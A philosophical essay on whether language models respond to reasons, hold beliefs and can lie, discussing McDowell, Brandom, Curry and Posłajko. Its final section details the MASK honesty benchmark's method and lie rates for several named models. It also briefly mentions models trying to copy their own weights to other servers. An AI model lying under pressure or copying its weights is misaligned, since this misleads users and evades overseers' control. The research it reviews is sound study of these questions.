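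McDowell's account of second nature addresses the worry that, on his view, the ability to respond to reasons can look supernatural because the laws of nature don't explain it. Many philosophers try to avoid this problem by reducing reasons to something the laws do cover. McDowell thinks the reduction is unnecessary, because children become rational through an ordinary upbringing that involves nothing supernatural. If he is right, an eliminativist can't object that the ability has no place in the natural world.

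### Three objections

Pietroski (1996), in *Critical Notice*, complains that McDowell never explains how people come to see what counts as a reason for what. Saying that they do so by acquiring a language explains nothing, because in McDowell's sense of "language" the two are the same thing. Pietroski also doubts that culture is the main cause. The changes of adolescence need a proper diet but come mainly from the child's genes, and the same might be true of reason.

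McDowell later used a very similar comparison for the opposite purpose. In a passage from 1999 that Macdonald quotes, he likens becoming responsive to reasons to acquiring secondary sexual characteristics. Both belong to normal human maturation, and he says he needs only the "bare invocation of *Bildung*" to show that neither is spooky. Tumulty (2008), in *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons*, defends this brevity. She argues that McDowell can show reason isn't alien to human beings by giving one plausible way they could come to have it, and can leave the details to psychologists.

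That is a fair answer to the worry about the supernatural, but it leaves McDowell's account of little use for judging anything other than a human child. Because he doesn't say which features of an upbringing matter, we can't tell whether a process with only some of them would work. His account also doesn't imply that upbringing is the only route. McDowell said that it isn't clearly intelligible for a creature to be *born* at home among reasons, but Pietroski can't see why not, and McDowell's argument doesn't depend on that claim.

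Another objection is that infants and animals seem to think without language. McDowell accepts that a cat stalking a bird really is aware of the bird, and says animals can be "on to things" without the space of reasons. Tumulty finds three ways of attributing mental states in McDowell's work. We speak of a thermometer only *as if* it had mental states. A cat really has them, but our words for them don't capture what things are like from its point of view. With adult humans, our words can capture this, and can give the reasons *for which* a person acts as well as the reasons why she does. Infants start out in the cat's position. They can already follow someone's gaze or prefer red blocks to green ones, and adults build on such responses when they teach.

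Nagase (2026), in *The Intimate Harmony Between the Intellect and Sensibility*, thinks the difference between people and animals is partly one of degree. Bees navigate by the sun and gravity outside the hive, and by smell inside it. They use each set of cues flexibly but can't combine the two to plan a route through the hive and out the other side. For Nagase, this sort of rationality is a matter of how well a creature connects its abilities, and language lets people connect almost anything with anything else. But Nagase thinks the deepest difference is that people who share a language also hold one another accountable.

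Tumulty is concerned with people whose rationality is seriously diminished. She describes a girl who drags her mother into the room where her brother is misbehaving, and who enjoys getting him into trouble. Suppose the girl will never be able to treat her own view of things as one among others, or to give what she sees as a reason for her beliefs. McDowell then has to describe her mind as he describes an animal's, although her family will naturally feel that they share her view of the world. Tumulty replies on his behalf that the girl is still *in* human social life without being fully at home in it. The girl responds to teasing and tale-telling, which exist only because other people are rational, even if she could not keep such practices going herself. Tumulty adds that none of this concerns the girl's moral status.

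The reply accounts for the girl's place in her family, but McDowell still has no category between the cat and the competent adult, where the girl seems to belong. A view like Nagase's, on which at least part of rationality comes in degrees, fits her case better. It is also easier to apply to a machine that has only some of the relevant abilities.

### What an initiate must be able to do

McDowell requires a person to be able to step back from whatever inclines her to believe something and ask whether it is a good reason. Robert Brandom, McDowell's colleague at Pittsburgh, describes in more detail what people do when they give and ask for reasons. Suppose Nadia tells Omar that the museum is closed on Mondays. In Brandom's terms, she has undertaken a *commitment*, which extends to whatever follows from her claim. She also needs an *entitlement* to it, which she has if she read the notice on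 the door. Omar keeps score of both. If he knows that the 14th is a Monday, he counts her as committed to the claim that the museum is closed on the 14th, whether or not she has noticed. He keeps a separate score of his own commitments and entitlements, since he may think the notice is out of date.

Put together, these views require four things of an initiate:

- *Responding to reasons as reasons*: she can ask whether a consideration really supports what she is inclined to believe or do.
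- *Accepting correction*: she gives up a claim when someone shows her that it is wrong, and not just because someone objects.
- *Keeping track of commitments*: she knows what she and others have claimed, and what follows from it.
- *Being answerable*: other people can rightly require her to defend what she said or take it back.

### How far each kind of training goes

Training on human text gives a model access to the store that McDowell describes. Picking up what supports what helps the model predict the next step of a proof or the verdict at the end of a judge's opinion. Keeping track of what each witness has claimed helps it predict the next line of a cross-examination, so it gets practice at keeping other people's scores. But at this stage the model is corrected only on what the writer wrote next, so it learns to predict fallacies as well as sound arguments, whereas somebody would sooner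 or later tell a child why a fallacy is wrong. Nor does anything make the model answerable, since it isn't yet telling anyone anything.

Training on feedback comes closer to what Leila's aunt does, because people mark some answers as better than others. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) applies Brandom's theory of meaning to language models and finds a normative element in this stage of training. In work described in *LLMs4All* (2025), Wang and colleagues compare this training with John Dewey's account of moral growth, though they think it stops short of full conceptual maturity.

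Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, objects that correcting a speaker means treating her as having undertaken a commitment that she must now defend or give up, as well as sorting her performances into good and bad. Someone who ticks the better of two answers doesn't treat the model this way. However, Leila had no commitments about property when she was two, and her aunt corrected her anyway. A more important difference is that the aunt could say *why* Leila had to give the spade back, and Leila could go on asking why. A ranking alone includes neither the reasons nor the chance to ask for them. If the people doing the ranking like answers that agree with them, training on their rankings will also make the model give way to objections, whether or not the objections are good.

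Correction within a conversation supplies the missing exchange. A user can tell the model that its conclusion doesn't follow, and the model can defend the conclusion or withdraw it, with everything either of them has claimed available in the text. But the correction may not outlast the conversation, whereas Leila's lessons permanently changed how she treated other people's things. If the model retracts a claim, it is hard to say what it would mean to hold the model to that retraction the following week.

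### Initiation or imitation

Cappelen and Dever (2025) take the boldest position in favour of models. In *Going Whole Hog*, they argue that systems like ChatGPT are complete linguistic and cognitive agents. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, and add that answering a question requires knowledge and that knowledge requires belief. They think critics go wrong by starting from the low-level mechanism and concluding that the system is "just" that. However, their argument depends on the initial claim that ChatGPT answers questions, and anyone who thinks that models imitate will say that they only seem to answer.

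Marchettoni (2025) uses Brandom's theory to conclude that a machine belongs in the space of reasons if it can offer reasons and demand them from others, however complex its network is. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that current models already respond to reasons to some extent, and that a modest ability is enough, since people don't always do what they have most reason to do either. A model has to track what its users want to deal with them at all, and according to *Against Coercion*, once it can respond to their reasons, nothing prevents it from responding to its own. That last step needs more support, because a detective can work out a burglar's reasons without sharing any of them. She has reasons of her own only because she wants something, such as to make an arrest.

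Sambrotta argues that models merely behave as rules require, which is different from following them. On this view, models have learned which words tend to go together, but statistical regularities, however intricate, never amount to a grasp of what one *ought* to infer. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) also holds that artificial systems can take part in communication without being able to join the practice of giving and asking for reasons.

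Sambrotta's argument has the same problem as the claim that models only predict the next word. A statistical description of a model doesn't rule out other descriptions of it, just as a description of Leila's synapses wouldn't rule out others of her. To show that a model has learned *only* which words go together, Sambrotta would need evidence about what it can and can't do.

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl to argue that language models can't learn or understand causal relations. Since understanding other minds requires a causal theory, he concludes that the models can't understand other minds and so can't tell anyone anything. The first premise looks doubtful. Pearl's point is that nobody can infer causes from correlations alone, but human writing also contains many reports of what happened when somebody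 changed something.

A student who reads a hundred finished proofs may memorise them or may learn to prove things. Models' having learned from the products of other people's reasoning is therefore also no objection to the idea that training on language can produce second nature.

### Frankish's chat game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, takes a position between the two camps. He deliberately adopts Dennett's theory of belief, the one that most readily credits machines with beliefs, and applies it to ChatGPT 3.5. The program's first answer was that the novelist Balzac had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. Its later answers were that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that an imaginary fan called Sally would go there to see where her favourite author had married. Frankish thinks we could have predicted these later answers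 only by attributing to the model the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. On this theory, language models have millions of beliefs.

People tell each other things because they want to inform, warn or persuade, and Frankish traces these wants to the needs of social animals. A language model has no needs, so he attributes to it a single desire, like a chess computer's desire to play chess. This is the desire to play what he calls the chat game, in which a player receives text and must produce replies that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On his account, a model that writes "Balzac married in Berdychiv" is making a move in this game and isn't asserting anything. Nor is it advising or apologising when its replies read like advice or apologies.

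Frankish also thinks that models have the higher-level abilities of a human mind without the simpler ones that support them. People can adopt a sentence as a premise and act on it. If I accept that a certain additive is bad for me and that these crackers contain it, I avoid them. Such commitments rest on abilities that we share with other animals and that serve our needs. A language model manipulates the sentences but has no food to avoid, and Frankish compares it to a "penthouse without the lower floors". McDowell could agree, since he describes reason as our special way of living an animal life.

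The argument depends on the model doing little besides chat. Frankish allows that if we considered only what people say, it might be simplest to interpret them as playing the chat game too. We attribute more desires to them because their talk fits with everything else they do. By that standard, we have more reason to attribute further desires to a model that acts as an agent than to the ChatGPT that Frankish questioned. Suppose the model orders a part for a broken boiler, notices that the supplier has sent the wrong one and arranges a replacement. We could predict this from a desire to get the boiler working, but not from a desire to chat well. *Against Coercion* also cites experiments in which models tried to copy their own weights to other servers, which is hard to explain as a move in a conversation. Frankish can still object that such desires answer to no need, but the chess computer's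 desire doesn't answer to one either.

### Telling the two apart

Much of what impresses people about chatbots isn't evidence of initiation rather than imitation. A chatbot gives reasons fluently, apologises for mistakes, explains what a fallacy is and takes back a claim on request, but human writing is full of examples of all this, so a good imitator would do the same. Experiments have also found that the reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer. Tumulty describes a visitor who wonders whether one member of a family is only parroting, while her relatives respond so skilfully that her words seem to express thoughts. Chatbot users may likewise be responding in ways that make a chatbot's words seem to express thoughts.

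Better evidence would come from cases in which imitation and responsiveness to reasons lead to different behaviour. Suppose a model has planned a school trip on the assumption that the museum opens on Mondays:

- One teacher points out, with evidence, that it doesn't. Another insists just as firmly, with none, that the museum has moved to another city. If the model gives in to both, it is responding to pressure. If it gives in only to the first, it is responding to the evidence.
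- Having accepted the correction, the model should change the coach booking and the order for packed lunches without a reminder, and leave the insurance alone. That would show that it keeps track of what depended on its claim.
- If the wrong opening hours came from an old website, it should start to doubt the ticket prices it found there as well, because it has lost its entitlement to them.

The details must be new, so that the same exchange can't have appeared in the model's training data. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) proposes a numerical measure of something similar, namely how well a model keeps to the obligations that assertions create. For example, anyone who asserts that Paris is the capital of France takes on an obligation not to deny that France is a sovereign country.

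Frankish remarks that a network trained on the records of millions of chess games would play fairly well but would sometimes make an illegal move. One such failure would prove little, because human beginners also make illegal moves. Beginners differ from the network in how they respond once somebody has explained the rule.

Sambrotta would not accept any such test, because he holds that no behaviour is enough to show that a system understands. Tumulty's discussion of Ludwig Wittgenstein suggests a reply. Doubting whether someone is really taking part in a conversation makes sense if there is a particular reason for doubt, and a model's training in imitation is a very good one. But a doubt that no possible reassurance could remove is no longer about *this* speaker. If a model kept passing such tests on unfamiliar matters, and its mechanism turned out to be nothing like a list of stored replies,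 it would be hard to say what the charge of imitation still meant for the first three conditions.

Answerability is different because it depends on more than what the model can do. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) uses Brandom's theory to describe models that claim more than they are entitled to, for instance by presenting a modest finding as settled. Readers then build on the claim, and nobody calls the model to account. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) conclude that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if at least one person accepts responsibility for them. Sambrotta thinks it is seldom clear who that would be in ordinary chatbot use.

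Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion seems too strong. A barometer that has been right for years gives me a reason to take a coat, even if nobody vouches for it. But I can't reproach the barometer when I get wet, and in this respect a chatbot is still more like the barometer than like Nadia. If she is wrong about the museum, Omar can complain to her, she may feel embarrassed, and she will probably check the notice more carefully next time because she wants him to keep trusting her. Frankish says models have "no skin in the game". A model that remembered its mistakes and had something to lose by them would be easier to hold responsible for what it said, though people would also have to start holding it responsible.

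Belshaw's title, *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"*, quotes the philosopher Pete Wolfendale. The phrase fits models that meet the first three conditions to some degree and barely meet the fourth. It also resembles what Tumulty says about the girl who told on her brother. But the girl lives among people who care what she does and would miss her, while a model's place in human life is so far much more limited.

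## Whether belief attribution is a discovery or a community's decision

In "Robots: Machines or Artificially Created Life?" (1964), Hilary Putnam imagined a robot called Oscar. The same psychological theory is true of Oscar and of human beings, and Oscar reports that things look red to him. Putnam concluded that whether Oscar is conscious calls for a decision rather than a discovery, because people have to decide whether to treat robots as fellow members of their linguistic community. He thought they should, since excluding someone for having a hard body seemed to him as silly as excluding them for the colour of their skin.

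Someone could agree with Putnam about consciousness and still think that people can discover what Oscar *believes*. But interpretivism seems to suggest the same conclusion about belief. If having a belief is being correctly interpretable as having it, something must determine which interpretations are correct, and perhaps the interpreters decide this themselves.

### Ideal and ordinary interpreters

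A fact is judgement-dependent if it depends on what suitable judges would say about it. Byrne takes interpretivism to be the claim that facts about belief are like this, and that we can know it just by understanding what belief is:

x believes that p if and only if an ideal interpreter, given suitable information, would conclude that x believes that p.

We can't simply define the ideal interpreter as someone who knows what everybody believes, since the same method could make any fact judgement-dependent. Byrne compares the formula with the idea that a state of affairs is good if and only if an impartial observer would judge it good. On that account a whole society can be wrong about what is good, and on Byrne's formula it could also be wrong about what a robot believes. So whether judgement-dependence makes belief attribution a decision rather than a discovery depends largely on who the judge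 is.

In *Folk Psychological Models and the Metaphysics of Belief*, Posłajko (2023) draws on Byrne and Uriah Kriegel to argue that no choice of judge is satisfactory. If she is ideal, her methods have so little to do with ordinary interpretation that the theory becomes useless. If she is an ordinary person, she can never be mistaken about what someone believes, yet people make such mistakes all the time.

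One of Byrne's examples shows how much more the ideal interpreter must know than an ordinary one. Suppose you notice a rabbit in long grass while thinking about something else. You give no sign of seeing it and forget it within minutes. You did believe a rabbit was there, since you would have mentioned it to a hunter if you had met one. An interpreter who watched everything you did would miss the belief. To find it, she must also know what you would have done in countless situations that never arose, which no ordinary interpreter, such as a neighbour or an anthropologist, knows.

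Once she has this information, it is hard to see what she contributes. Perhaps your belief just consists in what you would have done, and she merely discovers it. Engineers can get more of this information about a language model, because they can restore it to an earlier state and try thousands of other questions. But the same doubt arises, since their experiments seem to reveal what the model was already disposed to say.

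*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* argues that there is no principled way to limit what the interpreter knows so that she stays recognisably like us. We wouldn't want to deny that a creature with a bee's eyes has beliefs about ultraviolet colours merely because we can't see those colours. But if the interpreter may use optics to find these beliefs, she may use any other science as well.

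### A priest, a deacon and a parishioner

Devin Sanchez Curry (2021) accepts that the interpreters who matter are real people, but denies that this makes them infallible. *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence* describes a man who pretends to be an ethical vegetarian to impress his new boss. In her mental model, someone who believes that eating meat is wrong avoids burgers even when alone and means what he says about factory farms. The man does not fit this model, but his boss judges that he does because she has seen him only when he is keeping up the pretence. Curry holds that whether he has the belief depends on whether he fits her model, not on whether she judges that he does, so she is wrong by her own standard.

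However, people's models differ. *Interpretivism and norms* (Curry, 2020) imagines a priest and a deacon discussing a parishioner who has said that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing", but who comes to mass every Sunday and professes her faith with everyone else. The two men agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. The deacon takes her at her word and concludes that she does not believe in the resurrection. The priest concludes that she does, because he regards thoughtful participation in the life of the Church as the surest sign of belief.

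Davidson would say at least one of the men lacks evidence or is being unreasonable, because only one interpretation makes the best sense of her. Dennett would favour whichever man predicts her behaviour better, and would say there is no further fact about what she believes if they do equally well in the long run. Curry thinks both men are right. She has the belief in relation to the priest's model and lacks it in relation to the deacon's, just as a raspberry may have one colour for a person and another for a bear, though neither misperceives it.

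Curry's case against a single standard starts from what people use belief attributions for. Davidson emphasised making one another intelligible and Dennett emphasised prediction, but people also attribute beliefs to pass judgement, control others' behaviour and manage somebody's reputation. Psychologists have found that models of belief vary between cultures, and that people have more nuanced models of their own group than of outsiders. If no purpose is privileged, interpretivists can either deny that norms of interpretation help to constitute belief, as Curry prefers, or say that different norms do so in different contexts. Either way, two people can correctly give opposite answers about what someone believes.

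Curry doesn't expect this to happen often, because people teach, tease and pressure one another into using similar models. The priest and the deacon will agree about most parishioners. If the deacon later adopts the priest's model, he will be right to say that she believes, although he was also right when he denied it and nothing about her has changed.

That sounds like a change in what the deacon means by "believes". When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, Pluto stopped counting as one, but we needn't conclude that being a planet is relative to astronomers. Posłajko, following Paul Boghossian, makes the related objection that Curry's definition of relativism leaves it unclear whether the model is part of what each man asserts or only affects whether his assertion is true. If it is part of what they assert, the two men are talking past each other and could end the dispute by using two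 words.

The psychological evidence shows only that people use different models, so it doesn't settle whether belief attribution is a discovery or a community's decision. As Posłajko points out, someone who thinks that beliefs are sentences stored in the head could accept all of this evidence and regard the models as imperfect tools for working out which sentences are stored.

### What interpretation adds

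Curry (2023) replies in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism* that without interpreters' models, nothing would make a set of dispositions into one belief. A peach would contain the same chemicals in a world without digestive systems, but there would be no reason to call any of them nutrients. Similarly, the parishioner would still be disposed to kneel, recite and ask awkward questions if nobody had a model of belief, but these dispositions would not together make up a belief.

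Critics object that our ancestors must have had beliefs before they could interpret one another. Curry answers that we imagine these ancestors as believers by applying our own models to them. But if creatures who lived before there were any interpreters can count as believers because we apply our models to them, then presumably so can creatures in a world that never contains an interpreter. Belief then seems to depend only slightly on interpreters, who seem to do no more than classify what is there anyway.

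The argument continued in *Unreal Beliefs*, a 2025 special issue of *Studia Semiotyczne* on Posłajko's book of the same name. One contributor, Bruno Mölder, is an interpretivist who looks for a judge of belief somewhere between an ideal interpreter and an ordinary one. In *Belief*, Mölder holds that people have the beliefs that are "canonically ascribable" to them. An ascription is canonical if it makes the evidence about someone's behaviour, circumstances and background fit together, and would not need revising if somebody made it. Ordinary people's ascriptions can meet this standard but don't always.

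Mölder contrasts beliefs with boulders. A rock is a boulder if its diameter is more than 25.6 centimetres, which anyone can check with a tape measure. Telling what somebody believes takes a skill that nobody can fully write down, and Mölder concludes that interpretation helps to constitute belief. Posłajko, in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, asks whether this shows anything more than that beliefs are harder to identify than boulders. The doubt seems justified. An art historian may need a skill she can't reduce to rules to tell a Vermeer from a forgery, but her skill doesn't make the painting a Vermeer.

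Posłajko thinks that beliefs exist but are not real. Beliefs exist because people often meet the ordinary criteria for having them. To be real, in Posłajko's sense, they would also have to resemble one another in objective ways, figure in causal explanations and be explainable by more basic properties. Heads of state, for example, exist, but monarchs, ceremonial presidents and dictators have so little in common that nobody can make surprising generalisations about them. Posłajko thinks the same is true of people who share a belief.

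In *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, Curry answers with the example of poison. Poisons have no common chemistry but are alike in what they do to organisms, and nobody should doubt that they are real. Beliefs are alike in how they fit the models held by the people who attribute them, and they matter a great deal to those people. For example, if Alicja is right that her friends Jan and Lena believe Poland will qualify for the World Cup, she can make money by betting on how they will bet.

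Posłajko replies that we can predict very little from a belief. In an example borrowed from Crispin Wright, someone who believes that the sea is cold may refuse to bathe or may plunge in joyfully. But this shows only that we can predict little from a belief alone. If we also know that the person hates cold water, we can predict that they will stay on the beach. Similarly, a physicist can't calculate a body's acceleration from its mass without knowing the force on it, and this doesn't make mass any less real.

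Beliefs are not a matter of decision, whoever is right about this. Even Posłajko, who denies that beliefs are real, accepts that many attributions of belief are true.

### Two villages and one machine

Suppose an AI system plans winter deliveries for two villages, Norby and Sundby, on opposite shores of a lake. For weeks it sends every sledge by the road around the lake. When a villager asks why, it answers that the ice is too thin. If the villager objects, it immediately agrees that the ice is thick enough, but still sends the next sledge by the road.

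People in Norby count someone as believing what she acts on, so they say the planner believes the ice is too thin. People in Sundby say it doesn't, because they count someone as believing only what she will stand by. People in both villages know everything just described.

| View | Do the villages disagree about the planner? | Can either be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor: a belief is an inner state | Yes | Yes, whatever standards the villages use |
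| Davidson | Yes | Yes, if another interpretation makes better sense of the planner |
| Dennett | Yes | Yes, if its interpretation predicts less well; if both predict equally well, nothing settles the question |
| Mölder | Yes, if one community's standards apply to both | Yes, if its attribution would need revising |
| Curry | No, each is right relative to its own model | Only about how the planner is disposed to behave, or whether it fits the model |
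| Posłajko | They classify an unclear case differently | Not if the case is truly indeterminate, but either could be wrong about a clear one |

McDowell, who thinks that interpreters find out how things are, would also allow that one village may simply be wrong.

Further evidence could make the choice between these views matter less. Suppose the planner sends sledges straight across after a hard frost, once the sensors show half a metre of ice. Its routes evidently depend on how thick it takes the ice to be, and its agreement with objectors then looks like a polite way to avoid an argument. Norby's interpretation makes better sense of the planner and predicts more of what it does, so Davidson and Dennett would both side with Norby.

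Curry would say only that Sundby now has a good reason to change its model, and that its old attribution is still correct relative to the old model. But Curry accepts that not every model is a model of *belief*. A priest who counted people as believers for supporting the right football team and not laughing at his toupee would have a model of something else. A model of belief has to capture how someone takes the world to be. Some models do this better than others, and it is unclear why an attribution that relies on a model that does it badly should count as true.

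The evidence could also leave neither interpretation clearly better. Suppose the planner crossed thin ice on about half the days, with no pattern, and stood by its answer to about half of those who objected. The villages might then agree on a rule for such cases, as they might agree on how many trees make a wood. The rule would be their decision, but they would have to find out how the planner behaves before making it.

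### Guiding, stating and granting

People who call belief attribution normative may mean any of three things:

- *Norms guide attribution.* Interpreters follow standards when they work out what someone believes.
- *Attribution states a norm.* "The planner believes that the ice is too thin" means that the planner ought to do or think certain things.
- *Attribution grants a status.* To call the planner a believer is to admit it to the practice of giving and asking for reasons.

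Norms guide every kind of inquiry. As Schroeder observed, there are better and worse ways to interpret radio signals from quasars, but that doesn't make quasars normative. Curry thinks Davidson could answer that quasars exist whether or not anyone interprets their signals, whereas what people believe depends on how interpreters *ought* to interpret them. Even so, attributing a belief can be an ordinary report of fact. A court must follow rules of evidence in deciding whether the accused was in the house, but its finding is about where he was.

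Alicja's bets show that attributing a belief does more than state a norm. If she is wrong about what Jan and Lena believe, she will probably lose her money, whatever they ought to think. Posłajko would like to make our practice somewhat more normative. On Posłajko's account, ordinary people wrongly take beliefs to be inner causes, and we should stop using attributions to explain why people acted and use them to show what reasons would justify what they did. Such attributions would still have to fit the facts about people's conduct, but they would leave out something we want to know. The man who moved his hand had three aims that would have justified the movement, and we could not learn from a justification alone which one he acted on.

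Beisecker's *Whither Normativity?* (2017) comes closest to the idea that attributing a belief grants a status. Beisecker draws on Sellars to argue that attributing a belief both describes someone and places them in the space of reasons, where others can hold them to what they have said. Beisecker also compares the laws of folk psychology to laws of conduct. On this view, people mostly think as interpreters expect because others have trained them to think as they should, so rationality is partly a product of interpretation.

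People decide whether to grant a status, but their decision may depend on a discovery. A driver has no licence until the authorities issue one, however well she drives, but the examiner has to find out whether she can drive. Beisecker thinks we generally withhold full mental status from systems that show no sign of holding themselves to the relevant norms, and whether a system holds itself to those norms is a question of fact. Granting the status would be purely a decision only if no fact about the system could make it a mistake.

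This may explain why the villages disagree. Norby wants to know where the sledges will go, while Sundby wants to know whether it can rely on the planner's claims. Sundby won't treat the planner as vouching for a claim if the planner drops it at the first objection. Both villages can be right about what concerns them, and they would do better to acknowledge this than to argue about the word "believes".

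Putnam's decision is easiest to see in where we set the threshold for counting as a believer. Eric Schwitzgebel, another contributor to the special issue, expects people to find it apt to describe sufficiently complex robots as believers. In reply, Posłajko sets a higher threshold. A cross between a chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner might answer questions consistently and use its answers to get around, but Posłajko doubts that it would be a believer unless it also had plans and motivations of its own. Posłajko adds that we should ask whether calling robots believers would serve our social and moral aims.

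We can discover whether a robot has plans of its own, but we partly decide how much planning to require for belief. We can decide badly, for instance by requiring more of robots than we do of each other. Putnam's remark about hard bodies was a complaint about that kind of unfairness, and the complaint doesn't depend on any hidden fact about Oscar.

### Quasi-belief as a way to postpone the question

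Chalmers's notion of quasi-belief, which differs from Streumer's, may avoid the dispute because it requires only interpretable behaviour. The planner can have a quasi-belief about the ice even if real belief requires consciousness, a certain mechanism or a certain past. Block's machine and Swampman would each have millions of quasi-beliefs.

The concept of quasi-belief is useful to researchers who want to predict a system's behaviour without first settling what belief is. It also gives more weight to people's readiness to attribute beliefs to language models. Grzankowski and colleagues count this readiness as some evidence of belief, but it is better evidence of quasi-belief.

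But the definition leaves open whose interpretation counts. Norby will say that the planner quasi-believes that the ice is too thin, and Sundby will say that it doesn't, for the same reasons as before. Quasi-belief postpones the question of what a system must have, besides interpretable behaviour, to have beliefs. We would still need a standard of interpretation to settle the villages' dispute, and Davidson, Dennett, Mölder and Curry disagree about that standard.

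A thoroughgoing interpretivist has no further question to postpone, because on that view anything correctly interpretable as a believer is a believer. An eliminativist can accept quasi-beliefs just as easily, and say that humans have never had any other kind. Neuroscience could not show that people lack quasi-beliefs, because they are defined only by behaviour. Anyone who defends belief as something more than quasi-belief would have to say what more it involves, and people might turn out to lack it.

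## Saying that an AI system deceives or conceals what it knows

Saying that a system lied, deceived someone or concealed something is more serious than saying what it believes, because it attributes several attitudes at once and usually implies fault. Most attributions of belief, such as saying that a delivery planner thinks the ice is thin, are not accusations.

### What each charge presupposes

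Viktor is showing Ines, a prospective tenant, a flat with a damp bedroom wall. If he tells her that the flat has never been damp, he lies. If he truthfully says only that he repainted last month, hoping she will conclude that the walls are sound, and she does, he deceives her without lying. If he pushes a wardrobe in front of the stain so that she won't see it, he conceals the damp. But if he doesn't know about the damp and puts the wardrobe there because it fits, he isn't concealing anything, even though the wardrobe covers the stain.

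| | What happens | What the person believes | What the person intends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | She states that p | That p is false | That the hearer accept p as true |
| Deceiving | Someone acquires or keeps a false belief | That the belief is false, and that a certain act will produce or preserve it | That the other person hold it |
| Concealing | Someone fails to learn that p | That p, and that the other person may not know it | That the other person not find out |

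The definition of lying used here is the one *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) takes from the philosopher James Mahon. Under this definition, a true statement can be a lie. If Viktor wrongly thinks the wall is damp, he still lies when he denies it. A lie can also fail, whereas Ines has been deceived only if she comes to believe something false. Researchers often use "deception" for the attempt as well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome.

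An eliminativist must say that nobody has ever lied, since on that view there are no beliefs for a liar to contradict. Ren and colleagues likewise accept that an AI model which believes nothing cannot lie. A system with only quasi-beliefs can at most quasi-lie. Lying, deceiving and concealing also presuppose an aim about what somebody else will think, and a system could have millions of beliefs without having any such aim.

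### Four readings of one false statement

Davidson's interpreter begins with the sentences that a speaker holds true. Liars assert sentences they don't hold true, so she has to know whether a speaker is sincere before she can use what he says. With people, she can usually compare their words with their other conduct. Smith and colleagues point out that she can't do this with a model that only converses, because everything it does is an utterance. When two of its statements conflict, it isn't obvious which one to count as its belief.

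Suppose a model drafts a press statement for a lobbying group and writes that fewer than 5 per cent of Americans were poor in 2020. The official rate was 11.4 per cent. An interpreter could read the false statement in at least four ways:

- *A lie*: the model believes the rate was about 11 per cent and wants readers to think it was lower.
- *An error*: it believes the rate was below 5 per cent.
- *A role*: it is writing what a lobbyist would write, much as a novelist writes a villain's lines, and isn't telling anyone anything.
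- *No stable belief*: it gives different figures depending on how people ask.

The principle of charity doesn't settle whether a model's false statement is a lie or an error. Assuming that speakers are largely right about the world favours the lie, because a liar may well believe the truth, while assuming that speakers say what they think favours the error. The lie also makes sense only if the interpreter can find something the model gains by it, so she has to work out what the model wants at the same time as what it believes. Smith and colleagues describe belief, desire and action as a triad in which any two allow a guess at the third. Zoologists can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and infer its beliefs from what it does, but nobody has a comparable list of desires for language models.

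### How MASK separates lies from errors

Ren and colleagues built their benchmark to distinguish dishonesty from ignorance, which earlier tests had often confused. A test that rewards true answers makes a knowledgeable model look honest. MASK has 1,500 examples, and each works roughly like this:

1. The researchers give the model a *pressure prompt*, which gives it an incentive to say something false without instructing it to lie. The request for a lobbyist's press statement would be one.
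2. They ask the model about the same matter three times in a neutral way. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions.
3. A second language model works out what each reply commits the first one to, such as a poverty rate above 5 per cent.
4. If the neutral replies agree, a program treats them as the model's belief, B. It compares B with the statement made under pressure, S, and with the truth, T.

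The program records a lie if S ≠ B and an error if B ≠ T. A model that says 4 per cent both times is honest but wrong. The program doesn't count a lie if the model dodges the question under pressure or if its neutral replies conflict. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the program's 86.4 per cent of the time.

They tested 30 models from 2024 and earlier or early 2025. The table gives percentages for four of them.

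| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no consistent belief | Belief was accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 78.6 |
| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.5 | 21.5 | 51.0 | 33.6 |

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lied more often (a correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty). They lied more often partly because a model can lie only about matters on which it has a consistent belief, and small models have fewer consistent beliefs. When the researchers left out cases where a model had no such belief, the correlation with honesty became weaker but stayed negative. It disappeared when they also ran each prompt ten times and counted a model as lying on that prompt if it lied in any run.

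Instructions to be honest raised the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models by 12.2 and 8.8 percentage points, but the models still lied often. Other researchers have since used MASK to test remedies. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), for example, tests a method that alters a model's activations. According to Smith and colleagues, xAI uses MASK in its risk management framework.

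Ren and colleagues say that they measure belief by consistency and leave open whether models believe things as humans do. In practice this is an interpretivist measure, because it is based only on the model's answers and attributes no belief where they don't cohere. It also relies on something like Lewis's constraint that what a person is disposed to say normally reveals what he believes, with a neutral question taken to provide the normal conditions. The researchers cite discoveries about networks' internals, such as the representation of the board inside the Othello network, as grounds for taking beliefs in models seriously, but no such discovery affects a score. Fodor would therefore count the scores at most as evidence about beliefs.

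The definition of lying also requires an intent to mislead, which MASK doesn't test for. Ren and colleagues explain that they built this intent into the scenarios instead of checking for it in the model. Goldstein and Levinstein, whose paper Ren and colleagues cite in support of attributing beliefs, leave open whether models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals.

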